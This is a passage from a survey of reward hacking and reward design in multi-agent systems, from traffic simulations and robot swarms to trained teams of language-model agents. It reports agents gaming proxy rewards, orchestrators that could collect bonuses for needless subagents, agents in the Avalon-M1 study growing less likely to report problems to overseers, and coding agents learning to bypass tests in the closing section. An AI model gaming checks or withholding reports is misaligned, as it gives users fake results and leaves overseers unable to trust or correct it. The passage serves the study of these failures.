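In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 thousand. Training on average speed alone lowered it to −57.38 thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues then added a penalty for visiting states and actions that were rare under the base policy, which raised the true reward to −1.15 thousand, close to the −0.93 thousand reached by training on the true reward itself. They proved that such a penalty gives a lower bound on the change in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty.

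Penalising changes in the action probabilities worked nearly as well in traffic, but it brought no real improvement in simulations of insulin dosing and pandemic policy. A small change in an agent's actions can eventually lead it to very different states.

The two traffic studies found opposite correlations between average speed and the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of policies in training and found a negative correlation, the only one among the proxies they checked. Laidlaw and colleagues compared single steps under human-like driving and found a positive correlation. Whether a proxy correlates with the true reward therefore depends on whose behaviour is measured.

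Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, including in traffic. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' method still let policies reach states that the base policy never visited, because the network that estimates how unusual a state is had received too little training. Both methods depend on r, which a designer can only estimate.

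In a group of learners, an agent can keep to its base policy and still end up in unfamiliar states because the others have changed their policies. Neither paper tests this. A penalty that keeps the group in familiar states would have to apply to the agents' joint behaviour.

### Failures that take several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018, revised 2019) extends the earlier classification to interacting systems. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that harms its own outcome, because of what other agents do. He lists five modes, and the first two can occur without an adversary.

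**Accidental steering** occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so cause a failure that can also occur with one agent. In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises its own quantity without seeing the others'. Every agent's score is the total of these quantities if that total is at or below a threshold, and the negative of the total if it is above. With ten agents, a threshold of 10, and the constant in his formula set to zero, everyone scores 10 if each agent chooses 1, but −11 if each chooses 1.1. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets that each watch only their local stock. He also mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until a biology book was listed for tens of millions of dollars.

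**Coordination failure** occurs when agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible. In Manheim's model, agents divide a resource in proportion to their bids. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each. If both bid 1, each gets half of the resource and has 9 units left to use it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left. Manheim argues that agents can waste money in this way even if they all have the same goal.

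The other three modes require an opponent. In **adversarial optimisation**, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how others can influence the system, for instance by making trades that trick the victim into buying. In **input spoofing and filtering**, the opponent plants false evidence in the data the victim learns from, or hides true evidence. In **goal co-option**, the opponent controls a computer system the victim relies on and changes the victim's rewards, inputs or outputs.

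Manheim supports the list with toy models and cases from markets and other human institutions, not with experiments on learning agents. He also defines a multi-agent failure by harm to an agent's own outcome, whereas a designer cares about G. Two sellers that learn to keep prices high benefit themselves, so their behavior doesn't meet this definition, even if G is the buyers' savings. The schooling fish's behavior is a coordination failure because it shortens their own lives.

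### Are group failures Goodhart failures?

The argument for treating bad group outcomes under individual rewards as Goodhart failures has three premises:

1. Each individual reward stands in for G.
2. The reward and G agree on the behaviour that the designer foresaw.
3. Learning moves the group away from that behaviour, to where the two disagree.

The first premise, that someone chose the reward as a measure of a goal, holds for a warehouse whose owner writes every robot's reward in order to ship more orders. It doesn't hold for two sellers that belong to different firms, because each owner wants the profit itself and nobody chose it as a measure of the buyers' savings.

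The second premise is plausible because designers can easily picture all the agents behaving alike. If all ten fish follow the same policy, each one's expected lifespan equals the group's average, so the individual reward and G agree. In the corridor, each robot and the pair do better if both robots yield than if both push in. The individual reward and G disagree when one agent changes its behavior and the others do not, and each agent learns from that comparison.

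We can also check the corridor example against Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Suppose that under the base policy each robot yields or pushes in with equal probability, and let G be minus the total minutes lost. Over the four equally likely outcomes, robot 1's reward correlates with G at about 0.39, so it qualifies as a proxy. The base policy gives an average G of −4.5, but the robots end up at −6. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote their definition for a single policy, but if we extend it to a pair of learners, this is reward hacking.

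It is not a Goodhart failure in the two-stage sense, though. If both robots yield with probability p, the expected value of G is

2p² + 2p − 6

which falls whenever p falls. As the robots learn to push in, G gets worse from the start and never passes through a peak. The third premise holds, but the rise that should come first is missing.

A more serious objection is that the corridor and the schooling fish are odd examples of over-optimisation, because the proxy itself does badly in both. In the corridor, each robot's own reward drops from an average of −2.25 under random behaviour to −3 at the equilibrium, and the fish end with lower rewards than they could have had. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, the proxy ended high and the goal ended low. The difference matters in practice, because pushing the total reward higher would help the fish but would keep the cars on the ramp.

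A defender of the argument can reply that each agent still optimises well given what the others do. When three fleeing fish rejoin the school one after another, each one increases its own lifespan, the quantity it is maximising, but lowers the group's average, G. Over the three switches, G falls from 587 steps to 517. Replacing the proxy with the goal would remove the problem. If every fish were rewarded with the group's average lifespan, a fish in the full school would gain by leaving, because the average would rise from 517 steps to 546, and further switches of this kind would lead to the best mixture.

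The reply shows that an individual reward can be a bad guide to joint behaviour, but the gains it points to do not last. The first fish to rejoin goes from 530 steps to 590, then ends with 517 because the others rejoin too. Its reward is high only compared with what it would get by leaving again. This problem is an externality, and it affects the reward curve differently from a Goodhart failure. A designer watching the curve in the traffic case sees steady improvement while commutes get longer, whereas in the corridor the curve itself goes down.

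Using the group objective G as each learner's reward does not help with equilibrium selection. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt receives the pair's total, which is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. The reward is now G itself rather than a proxy for it. Two hunters who both hunt hare are still at an equilibrium, because either would lower the total from 6 to 3 by switching alone.

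The term "Goodhart's law" therefore fits best where the agents earn high rewards but score poorly on G, as on the highway ramp. The crowds that stood still to save energy resemble this case, as do Akella's three agents, which earned more reward while covering fewer landmarks. However, neither study reports that the goal first rose under the faulty reward, so "reward hacking" is the safer term for both. Social dilemmas such as the corridor fit only if a Goodhart failure requires neither an initial rise in the goal nor a high proxy. Agents stuck hunting hare in a stag hunt do not fit, and neither do agents that failed to learn.

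Calling every unintended group outcome a Goodhart failure makes it harder to see which repair to try. A designer can address a Goodhart failure by correcting the reward, stopping training early or keeping the agents close to a trusted policy. In a stag hunt, none of these repairs gets two hunters out of the hare equilibrium if they start there.

The agents that had to pass on a key did worse than agents acting at random because they failed to learn what their rewards already favoured. A designer could easily blame the poor result on an over-optimised proxy instead.

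## Rewards computed from an agent's effect on the group

A robot that pushes into the corridor delays the other robot, but the first robot's reward doesn't count that delay. One fix is to reward each agent by the amount its action changed the group objective G.

Wolpert and Tumer developed such a reward at NASA in the late 1990s. For a joint action a, the difference reward of agent i is

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

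where a₋ᵢ is what the other agents do and cᵢ means that agent i takes a fixed default action or is absent. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never lived.

### Why a higher reward means a higher G

Suppose agent i switches from action aᵢ to a′ᵢ while the others carry on as before. The subtracted part contains only the default action and the other agents' actions, so it stays the same and cancels:

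Dᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

A switch that raises the agent's reward therefore raises G by the same amount. The joint action with the highest G is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can raise G on its own. If agents switch one at a time, and only when their own reward rises, G rises with every switch until no agent can raise it alone.

Rewarding every agent with G gives the same guarantee, since this is the same as subtracting zero. The subtraction helps by removing much of the variation caused by other agents, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

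### Ten drivers and two roads

Ten drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and road B always takes 10. If k drivers choose A, the total time is

k² + 10(10 − k)

which is lowest, at 75 minutes, when k = 5.

Suppose first that each driver's reward is minus its own travel time. With eight drivers on A, a driver on B saves a minute by joining them. With nine on A, the driver still on B would take 10 minutes on either route. The equilibria therefore have nine or ten drivers on A, with total travel times of 91 and 100 minutes respectively.

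Now let G be minus the total travel time, and let the default be staying at home. Removing a driver from B cuts the total by 10 minutes, so a driver on B receives a reward of −10. Removing one of the k drivers on A cuts it by k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 minutes, so a driver on A receives −(2k − 1). Of those 2k − 1 minutes, k are the driver's own trip, and the other k − 1 are the delay the driver causes, one minute for each other driver on A.

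| Drivers on A | Own time on A | Charge on A | Charge on B | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 76 |
| 9 | 9 | 17 | 10 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 100 |

With six drivers on A, each of them gains by moving to B. With four, a driver on B can reduce its penalty from 10 to 9 by moving to A. The only stable outcome is five drivers on A. Compared with all ten taking A, five drivers arrive five minutes earlier and nobody arrives later.

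The charges at this equilibrium add up to 95 minutes, although the drivers spend a total of only 75 minutes on the road. A designer who uses difference rewards still has to measure G separately, because the sum of the rewards does not track it.

The choice of default affects the size of the rewards but not the drivers' decisions. If the default is taking road B, a driver on B gets a penalty of 0 and a driver on A gets a penalty of 2k − 11. Both penalties are 10 lower than before, so the difference between them is unchanged. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives the general result that rewards of this kind stay aligned with G whichever default the designer picks.

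### A bar with seven nights

Wolpert and colleagues tested the reward on a larger crowding problem. Each week, 168 agents chose which of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x agents was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six agents and close to zero for a large crowd. Six agents per night would account for only 42 of the 168, so the best plan is to put six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

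They compared three rewards. The table gives the group's weekly total in a typical run after 2,000 weeks.

| Each agent's reward | Group total |
|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole group's total | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 |

The equal shares gave the worst result even though they add up to exactly G. Agents spread out evenly, about 24 to a night, and spoiled all seven nights. In the earlier three-part split, the objective gap is zero and the loss comes from conflict.

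Under the difference reward, 132 agents stay on a worthless night because moving to a good night would slightly lower their reward. One agent more or less barely changes the value of the crowded night, but a seventh agent on a good night lowers that night's value by about 0.03.

The team reward gives agents the same incentives as the difference reward, and it also eventually led them to the best plan. This took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward, because each agent's reward also changed with the choices of 167 others. The team reward also requires more communication, since an agent can calculate its difference reward knowing only how many guests came on its own night.

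### Lazy agents and free riders

Agents with a team reward may also learn to contribute little or nothing while still collecting the reward for what the others achieve. Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024) call this the lazy agent problem in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots*.

If every agent receives the whole of G and effort carries no penalty, laziness is a failure of learning. A lazy agent that could raise G would also raise its own reward, but it has had no clear evidence of this. Free-riding in the economist's sense arises under a different reward. Suppose ten robots split a 5-point bonus for moving a shelf, and each robot that pushes loses 1 point. Even a robot whose push is essential gets only half a point from the bonus, so it does better by standing back. Giving each robot the full 5 points would solve the free-riding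 problem, and a difference reward addresses both free-riding and the learning failure as long as G includes the penalty for pushing.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof covers only one agent switching at a time, so a group can still get stuck in a poor outcome that no agent can improve by switching alone, as when both hunters hunt hare. A good outcome can also be lost when several agents switch at once. If three robots go to a shelf that takes two to lift, each has a difference reward of zero, because the other two could lift it alone. Any one robot can leave without harm, but if two leave in the same round, the remaining robot cannot lift the shelf.

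The reward also leads agents to optimize G just as reliably when G is the wrong objective. Suppose the town in the driving example has sensors only on road A, so that G is minus the minutes spent there. A driver on A still receives a penalty of 2k − 1, but a driver on B now receives none. All ten drivers take B, and the total driving time is back at 100 minutes.

Difference rewards calculated separately at each step can reward an agent for creating a problem that it later solves. In another constructed case, a robot can jam a door in the first step, which loses the group 1 point, and hold it open in the second. The group earns 10 points in the second step if the door is open. Jamming the door earns the robot −1 in the first step and 10 in the second, because the group then depends on it to hold the door open. Leaving the door alone earns the robot nothing, because the door stays open without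 its help. The robot therefore gains 9 points by jamming the door, while the group ends up 1 point worse off than if the robot had left it alone.

The program can avoid this by removing the robot from the whole run. The group earned 9 points with the robot and would have earned 10 without it, so the robot receives −1. Wolpert and colleagues' theorem also requires the subtracted part to hold fixed everything the agent's choice can affect, including what happens later.

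### Estimating the group without one agent

The group without agent i never exists, so researchers have to estimate how it would have performed. Heuthe and colleagues did this by simulation. Their robots were laser-driven spheres like those Löffler and colleagues trained to forage, and their system could control up to 200 at once. The spheres had to turn a rod 100 micrometres long that was too heavy for one sphere to move effectively.

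After each ten-second action, the program returned to the state before it, removed one robot, and simulated the step to see how far the rod would have turned. It repeated this for every robot. The simulation was crude, so the program rescaled its results to match the experiment. Suppose the real rod turned 4 degrees, while the simulated rod turned 5 degrees with all the robots and 4 without robot i. The program scales the result without robot i to 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 degrees and credits robot i with the remaining 0.8.

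Groups of 30 to 35 robots learned the task in the real experiment. After about ten episodes they had learned to approach the rod, and from about the twentieth they gathered at its two ends and pushed in opposite directions. The reward had no term for the rod's ends or for grouping. In Heuthe and colleagues' comparisons, robots learned faster and performed better with this reward than with a team reward. A hand-written reward for each robot's turning force also worked less well than this reward, because it biased the robots towards one strategy.

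In a second task, the robots had to carry the rod to a target. They trained in simulation, and the real swarm succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence for difference rewards, since every robot also received 500 points when the group finished, while the individual rewards mostly lay between 0 and 1. The per-step comparison restarts from the real state each time, so the guarantee applies only to single actions, not whole episodes.

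The rotation policy kept working when the researchers replaced up to 20% of the robots' actions with random ones. It did less well when they more than doubled the group's size, because robots crowded around the rod and hindered those pushing. Larger groups trained in simulation did not have this problem. Even with an aligned reward, crowding can return if robots are added after the group has learned its policy.

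### Robots that can measure only time

Some robots cannot observe G at all while they work. A robot that is out searching for items does not know how many the others have brought home. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, start from an older reward that uses only a robot's own clock. After each near-collision the robot spends A seconds getting clear and then P seconds working before the next one, and it learns to minimise

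A/(A + P)

the share of its time lost to avoidance. This can hurt the swarm. At the entrance to the nest, a robot coming in should back off and let others out, but backing off takes time, so the robot learns to push forward.

Kaminka and Douchan replaced this with the difference reward for the sum of all the robots' lost shares. A robot cannot see how long it delays its neighbours, so it has to guess. If n robots are nearby and the guess is A₀ seconds each, the robot minimises

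(A + nA₀)/(A + P)

The choice of guess matters a great deal. In an invented example, a robot with three neighbours can either push forward, losing 2 seconds in every 10, or back off, losing 5 seconds in every 20. Lower scores are better.

| Guessed delay per neighbour | Pushing forward | Backing off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Same as the robot's own delay | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shortest average delay of any method (2 s) | 0.80 | 0.55 |

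The second guess multiplies both scores by four, so it can't change the robot's choice while the number of neighbours stays the same. The third works like a fixed penalty for each collision, so it favours the method that leads to fewer collisions.

The results were mixed. In a simulated warehouse, robots using a standard learning algorithm did best with the old selfish reward, while robots using an algorithm that gave more weight to longer intervals between collisions did best with the third guess. In hour-long runs with four real robots, no learning method beat having every robot use the same short evasive move. With eight, the robots in the best swarms responded to collisions in different ways. The experiments support letting robots in larger groups behave differently from one another more clearly than they support any particular estimate of the difference reward.

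Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, reviews 15 years of this work and reports better results from the versions that estimate a robot's effect on others. He also asks what it means for a robot to be absent from a collision. Perhaps there would have been no collision and the neighbours would have kept working, or perhaps the robot cleared the way and they would have stayed stuck without it. Suppose a second of work is worth β and a second of avoidance is worth −α. Under the first interpretation, the robot's reward falls by α + β for every second a neighbour spends avoiding, and under the second, it rises by α + β for every second a neighbour works.

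A neighbour is always doing one or the other, so over a whole run the two totals differ by a fixed amount per neighbour per second. If the number of neighbours does not change, both totals favour the same behaviour. A robot can still reach different conclusions from them if it scores each collision separately without allowing for the interval's length.

### Blame for side effects

Agents can also do their own jobs well and cause harm only in combination. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives the example of warehouse robots that each carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor. One robot causes no trouble, but several together block the way for human workers. The paper represents this harm as a joint penalty R(s), which a central program has to divide among the robots.

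For each robot, the program finds the lowest penalty that would have resulted if only that robot's relevant features had been different, for instance if it had carried a smaller shelf. Write δᵢ for the amount by which this lowers R(s), and R* for the largest penalty possible. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot i's score is

bᵢ = ½(R* + δᵢ)

and it bears the fraction bᵢ/(b₁ + … + bₙ) of the penalty.

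The shares always add up to the joint penalty, which difference rewards do not guarantee. However, the R* in the formula spreads blame even to robots that could not lower the penalty. Suppose R* is 10 and the current penalty is 6. Two robots have large shelves, and either could lower the penalty by 2 with a smaller shelf. A third has a small shelf and could not lower the penalty at all. The scores are 6, 6 and 5, so the third robot bears 1.8 points of the penalty and the others 2.1 each. In general, a robot that could not lower the penalty gets at least half as much blame as the most responsible one.

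The robots then plan again, putting their own tasks first and using the penalty only to choose among equally good ways of doing them, so some side effects may remain. The table shows how often each method led two real robots into states with side effects in a test.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No correction | 40.3% |
| Difference reward, as adapted by Rustagi and Saisubramanian | 38.9% |
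| Reward that mixes a robot's own task with care for others | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment | 10.3% |

The comparison put the difference reward at a disadvantage that the results don't show. The winning version used supervised learning to predict penalties in situations the robots had not yet visited, but the difference reward did not. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's version of the difference reward also compared each robot's state with the worst available alternative instead of a fixed default. All the methods depend on a central program that is given the side effects and their severity in advance, so no robot would be blamed for blocking a fire exit if nobody had listed that as a side effect.

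### Individual rewards as a guide to a team policy

When team rewards are rare, a designer may want to use hand-written individual rewards to speed up learning without letting them decide the final behaviour. In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train two policies for each agent. One learns from the individual reward and gathers all the experience. The other learns from the team reward using that experience. Early in training, a penalty for differing keeps the team policy close to the individual one. Later, the penalty instead moves the individual policy towards the team policy. After training, each agent uses only its team policy.

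One of their tests put the two rewards in direct conflict. Three agents had to attack a landmark together, and each was penalized for its distance from the landmark and for collisions. The landmark was much smaller than the agents, so they could not all reach it without colliding. Agents trained on individual rewards alone approached the landmark and then attacked less and less often as they learned to keep apart. The two-policy agents accepted the collisions and earned a much higher team reward.

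Wang and colleagues also trained a five-a-side football team for 50 million steps. The team reward was 1 point per goal, and the individual rewards covered position, shots, passes and possession. With individual rewards alone, the team soon scored far more than one trained only on goals, but its scoring fell after about 15 million steps. They infer that the players had found better ways to collect individual rewards. If so, this is a Goodhart failure in a group of learners, in which optimizing the individual rewards first raised the team's scoring and then lowered it.

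The two-policy team averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. The team trained only on goals caught up near the end of training. The second policy therefore mainly sped up learning. It would not help if the team reward were wrong or if the agents' owners had no common goal.

### Sharing part of the reward

Agents with separate interests can pool some of their rewards. For example, each of the ten drivers could keep part of its own reward and put the rest into a pool that all ten divide equally. The equilibria of the resulting game are easy to calculate.

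| Share pooled | Drivers on A | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 or 10 | 91 or 100 |
| 50% | 9 | 91 |
| 90% | 7 | 79 |
| 100% | 5 | 75 |

Pooling half the reward barely helps, because each driver bears only a tenth of the pooled losses. A driver then weights a minute of its own time at 0.55 and a minute of anyone else's at 0.05.

Agents that have to learn may do better by pooling only some of their rewards, although the table suggests pooling everything. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) trained three teams of two agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Each agent learned how to behave and, on a slower schedule, how much reward to keep, share with its teammate or share with everyone.

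These agents started from full sharing and ended up earning 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents with a fixed rule of sharing within their team earned slightly more than these agents, but less equally. When Tilbury and Radke gave the learned shares to a new group and held them fixed, that group earned the most, and its rewards were more equal than those under the fixed team rule. Full sharing removes the conflict between agents but makes each agent's reward noisier, and in this game agents earned more with some conflict and clearer feedback.

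### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also change one another's incentives directly. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1 point. The best total for two agents is 9. Ordinary learners with individual rewards finished below zero because no agent had a reason to stay at the lever.

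Adding an action that gives another agent points worked only occasionally, because receiving points changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, and a standard learner counts only what it earns in the current one. Yang and colleagues' agents learn how many points to give in a separate step. An agent gives points, waits for the recipient to update its policy, and then adjusts the amount according to how the new behaviour affected its own score. Pairs of these agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three, in which two must pull the lever, came close to their best possible total of 8.

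A paying agent still maximizes its own reward, so it can exploit an agent that cannot pay it back. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two paying agents learned to cooperate. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner, the payer defected and paid the other to cooperate, for a combined reward near −3 instead of the −2 from mutual cooperation. A payment of just over 1 point is enough for this. It leaves the payer with about −1, the same as under mutual cooperation, and the recipient with about −2. Yang and colleagues say that how to prevent such exploitation is an open question.

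Payments can also stop working when the rewards around them change. In the corridor game, a robot needs a payment of more than 2 points to yield regardless of what the other robot does, because yielding to a robot that pushes in delays it by 2 extra minutes. If the designer starts counting in seconds, the payment must exceed 120 points, and a payment of 3 no longer has any effect. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that rescaling the rewards to a standard range before each update does not solve this problem. Rescaling keeps learning stable, but pushing in remains the better choice.

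The DRIVE method has agents exchange differences between their rewards instead of fixed amounts. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its neighbour a request, and the neighbour replies with the gap between its own average reward and the sender's latest reward. Once those averages have settled, this exchange swaps the two agents' payoffs whenever one exploits the other. In the corridor, a robot that pushes in against a yielding one would get −5, and the yielding robot would get 0. Yielding is then better whether the other robot yields (−1 against −5) or pushes in (0 against −3), and this holds whether rewards are measured in seconds, hours or any other unit.

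Altmann and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose rewards grew steadily during training. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating. Agents using Yang and colleagues' method and agents exchanging fixed tokens cooperated less over time, although both groups had kept cooperating when the rewards stayed constant. DRIVE's exchange depends on honest replies, because a robot that reported a false average could shift reward from its neighbour to itself. This matters mainly when different companies train the two robots.

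## Bonuses and penalties in training teams of language models

AI laboratories also use shared rewards, bonuses and penalties to train teams of language models. In a typical team, a main agent, often called the orchestrator, splits a task among subagents, which each do a part and report back. Every agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and record of the work so far. Its actions are the text it writes, which can include commands to search the web, run code or create another agent.

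Training needs tasks whose results a program can score, such as code that has to pass tests. The team attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for the outcome may arrive only after hours of work, and it doesn't favour a fast team over a slow one. Designers therefore add reward terms for delegating work, finishing subtasks or saving time.

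### Kimi K2.5 and the bonus for creating helpers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes one such reward in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Its orchestrator learns from

r = r_perf + λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks that they complete.

The bonus for creating subagents is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. Moonshot describes this as a local optimum. Presumably an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating scores worse when it tries, so it stops delegating before it learns to do it well, much as the simulated pedestrians learned to stand still before they discovered the benefit of walking.

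But the bonus also gives the orchestrator a reason to create needless subagents, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finishing bonus is meant to prevent this, but an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that always finish. Moonshot also shrinks λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the final result counts by the end. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that the orchestrator then can't keep collecting bonuses for needless subagents.

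Moonshot limits the number of critical steps in an attempt. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. If the same 60 steps are divided evenly among the subagents, it counts as 21. Adding a fourth subagent that takes five pointless steps leaves the count at 21, so it brings neither a benefit nor a penalty under this measure.

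Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are frozen copies of an earlier model, because a correct final answer does not show that every subagent did well. With a single learner, a bad outcome can't come from a conflict between learners.

On broad web searches, the team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right items it found with the share of its finds that were right, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But *Orchestration Traces* points out that Moonshot has not published enough detail to reproduce the method, including tests with individual components removed. The contribution of each bonus is therefore unknown.

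Running many subagents at once does not always finish the work sooner. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time relative to running the same work in sequence. Moonshot has since extended the approach to teams of up to 300 subagents with Kimi K2.6, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

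### DeepSeek's collaboration bonus and latency penalty

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a team mode in which a lead agent creates teammates that persist throughout the task, message one another and edit the same files. The reward combines task performance, a collaboration bonus for delegating and communicating, and a latency penalty for the time the team takes.

Measured time would depend on how busy the computers were, so DeepSeek uses a calculated time instead. A program builds a graph showing which pieces of work had to finish before others could start. It assigns each piece a time based on the amount of text read and written, adds the measured running time of any tools, and finds the chain of dependent pieces with the longest total time.

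Suppose the lead plans for 2 minutes, two teammates work for 10 and 6 minutes, and the lead combines their results in 3. The longest chain is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 minutes. If the 6-minute job can't begin until the other ends, the chain grows to 21 minutes, so the penalty favours plans in which teammates don't wait for each other. However, the faster teammate in the original plan could spend its 4 spare minutes sending useless messages without adding latency, as long as reading them didn't delay anyone on the longest chain. A collaboration bonus that counted messages would reward this. DeepSeek does not give the formula for its bonus or the weights of the three terms, so it is unclear whether its reward has this flaw.

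DeepSeek's preliminary tests compared its best team setups with its best single agents under the same time limits. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the share of attempts that scored at least 95% peaked at 30.0% for teams and 20.4% for single agents. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder test, teams averaged 32.9% after 20 hours and single agents averaged 28.2%. A team can do more computing in the same time, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from cooperation and how much from extra computing. DeepSeek also reports no comparison with teams trained without the bonus or the penalty.

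*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of ten DeepSeek agents with equal numbers of agents working independently, keeping the best result from each. Teams led on three of eight tasks, although on one of these their lead shrank from 11% with 10 agents to 2% with 100. The two approaches tied on three tasks, and independent agents led on the other two, although on one of these they led only until both approaches reached the maximum score.

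### One reward for nine agents

The company General Reasoning trained a whole team of agents at once without estimating each agent's contribution. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same neural network and communicate through a message board. They can take different roles because each has its own instructions and history.

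The program adds up the rewards earned across the organisation and compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task. If an attempt earns 0.7 and the average is 0.5, everything the agents wrote in it becomes more likely, including the work of a specialist that contributed nothing. This is the same credit assignment problem that makes lazy agents possible in simulated teams. Zarov and colleagues relied on large batches of attempts to average out the noise.

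In addition to the collective reward, there was a penalty for each position an organisation left unfilled, which served much the same purpose as Moonshot's bonus for creating subagents. There were also small penalties for faulty commands. Each attempt had a deadline instead of a latency penalty, and the deadline rose from 2 hours to just over 5 during training. Working in parallel increased the reward only if it let the team earn more before the deadline. Two attempts with equal earnings received equal rewards even if one finished sooner.

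Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The table compares the trained model in four arrangements on five of those tests. The third column shows the scores of a single agent that had to write as much as the whole organisation. The last column shows the scores when eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose among their answers.

| Test | One agent | Organisation, up to eight hires | One agent, equal output | Eight separate agents |
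|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

Where the organisation beat the single agent, about four fifths of its advantage disappeared once the single agent had to write as much as the organisation did. The clearer benefit was speed. The organisation reached similar average scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed to write that much, and in just over half the time eight separate agents needed. More hires did not always help: on software repair, an organisation with two hires scored 35.3%, well above the one with eight.

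Several unrewarded patterns became more common during training. In software-building tasks, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and specialists planned or offered to help teammates in nearly 60% of runs, up from 10%. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on single-agent tasks alone, so they can't attribute these changes to the collective reward.

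Agents also became less likely to report problems to people during training, an unwanted change that training did not reward. Zarov and colleagues placed agents in invented scenarios where the agents could act harmfully or report a problem. The agents almost always refused to do harm. In a scenario about taking control from a human committee, agents reported to an independent inspector in every run at training step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onward. Reports of a planned cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to none. When engineers faced pressure to approve an unsafe product, the share who told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68% and ended at 53%. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

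### A learned shortcut that spreads between coders

An agent's reward can also affect teammates that are not learning. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained coding agents with an automatic test that they could pass without solving the problem. The models had earlier been given synthetic documents about how such tests work. During training, some learned to bypass the test and came to pass it more often than they solved the problem.

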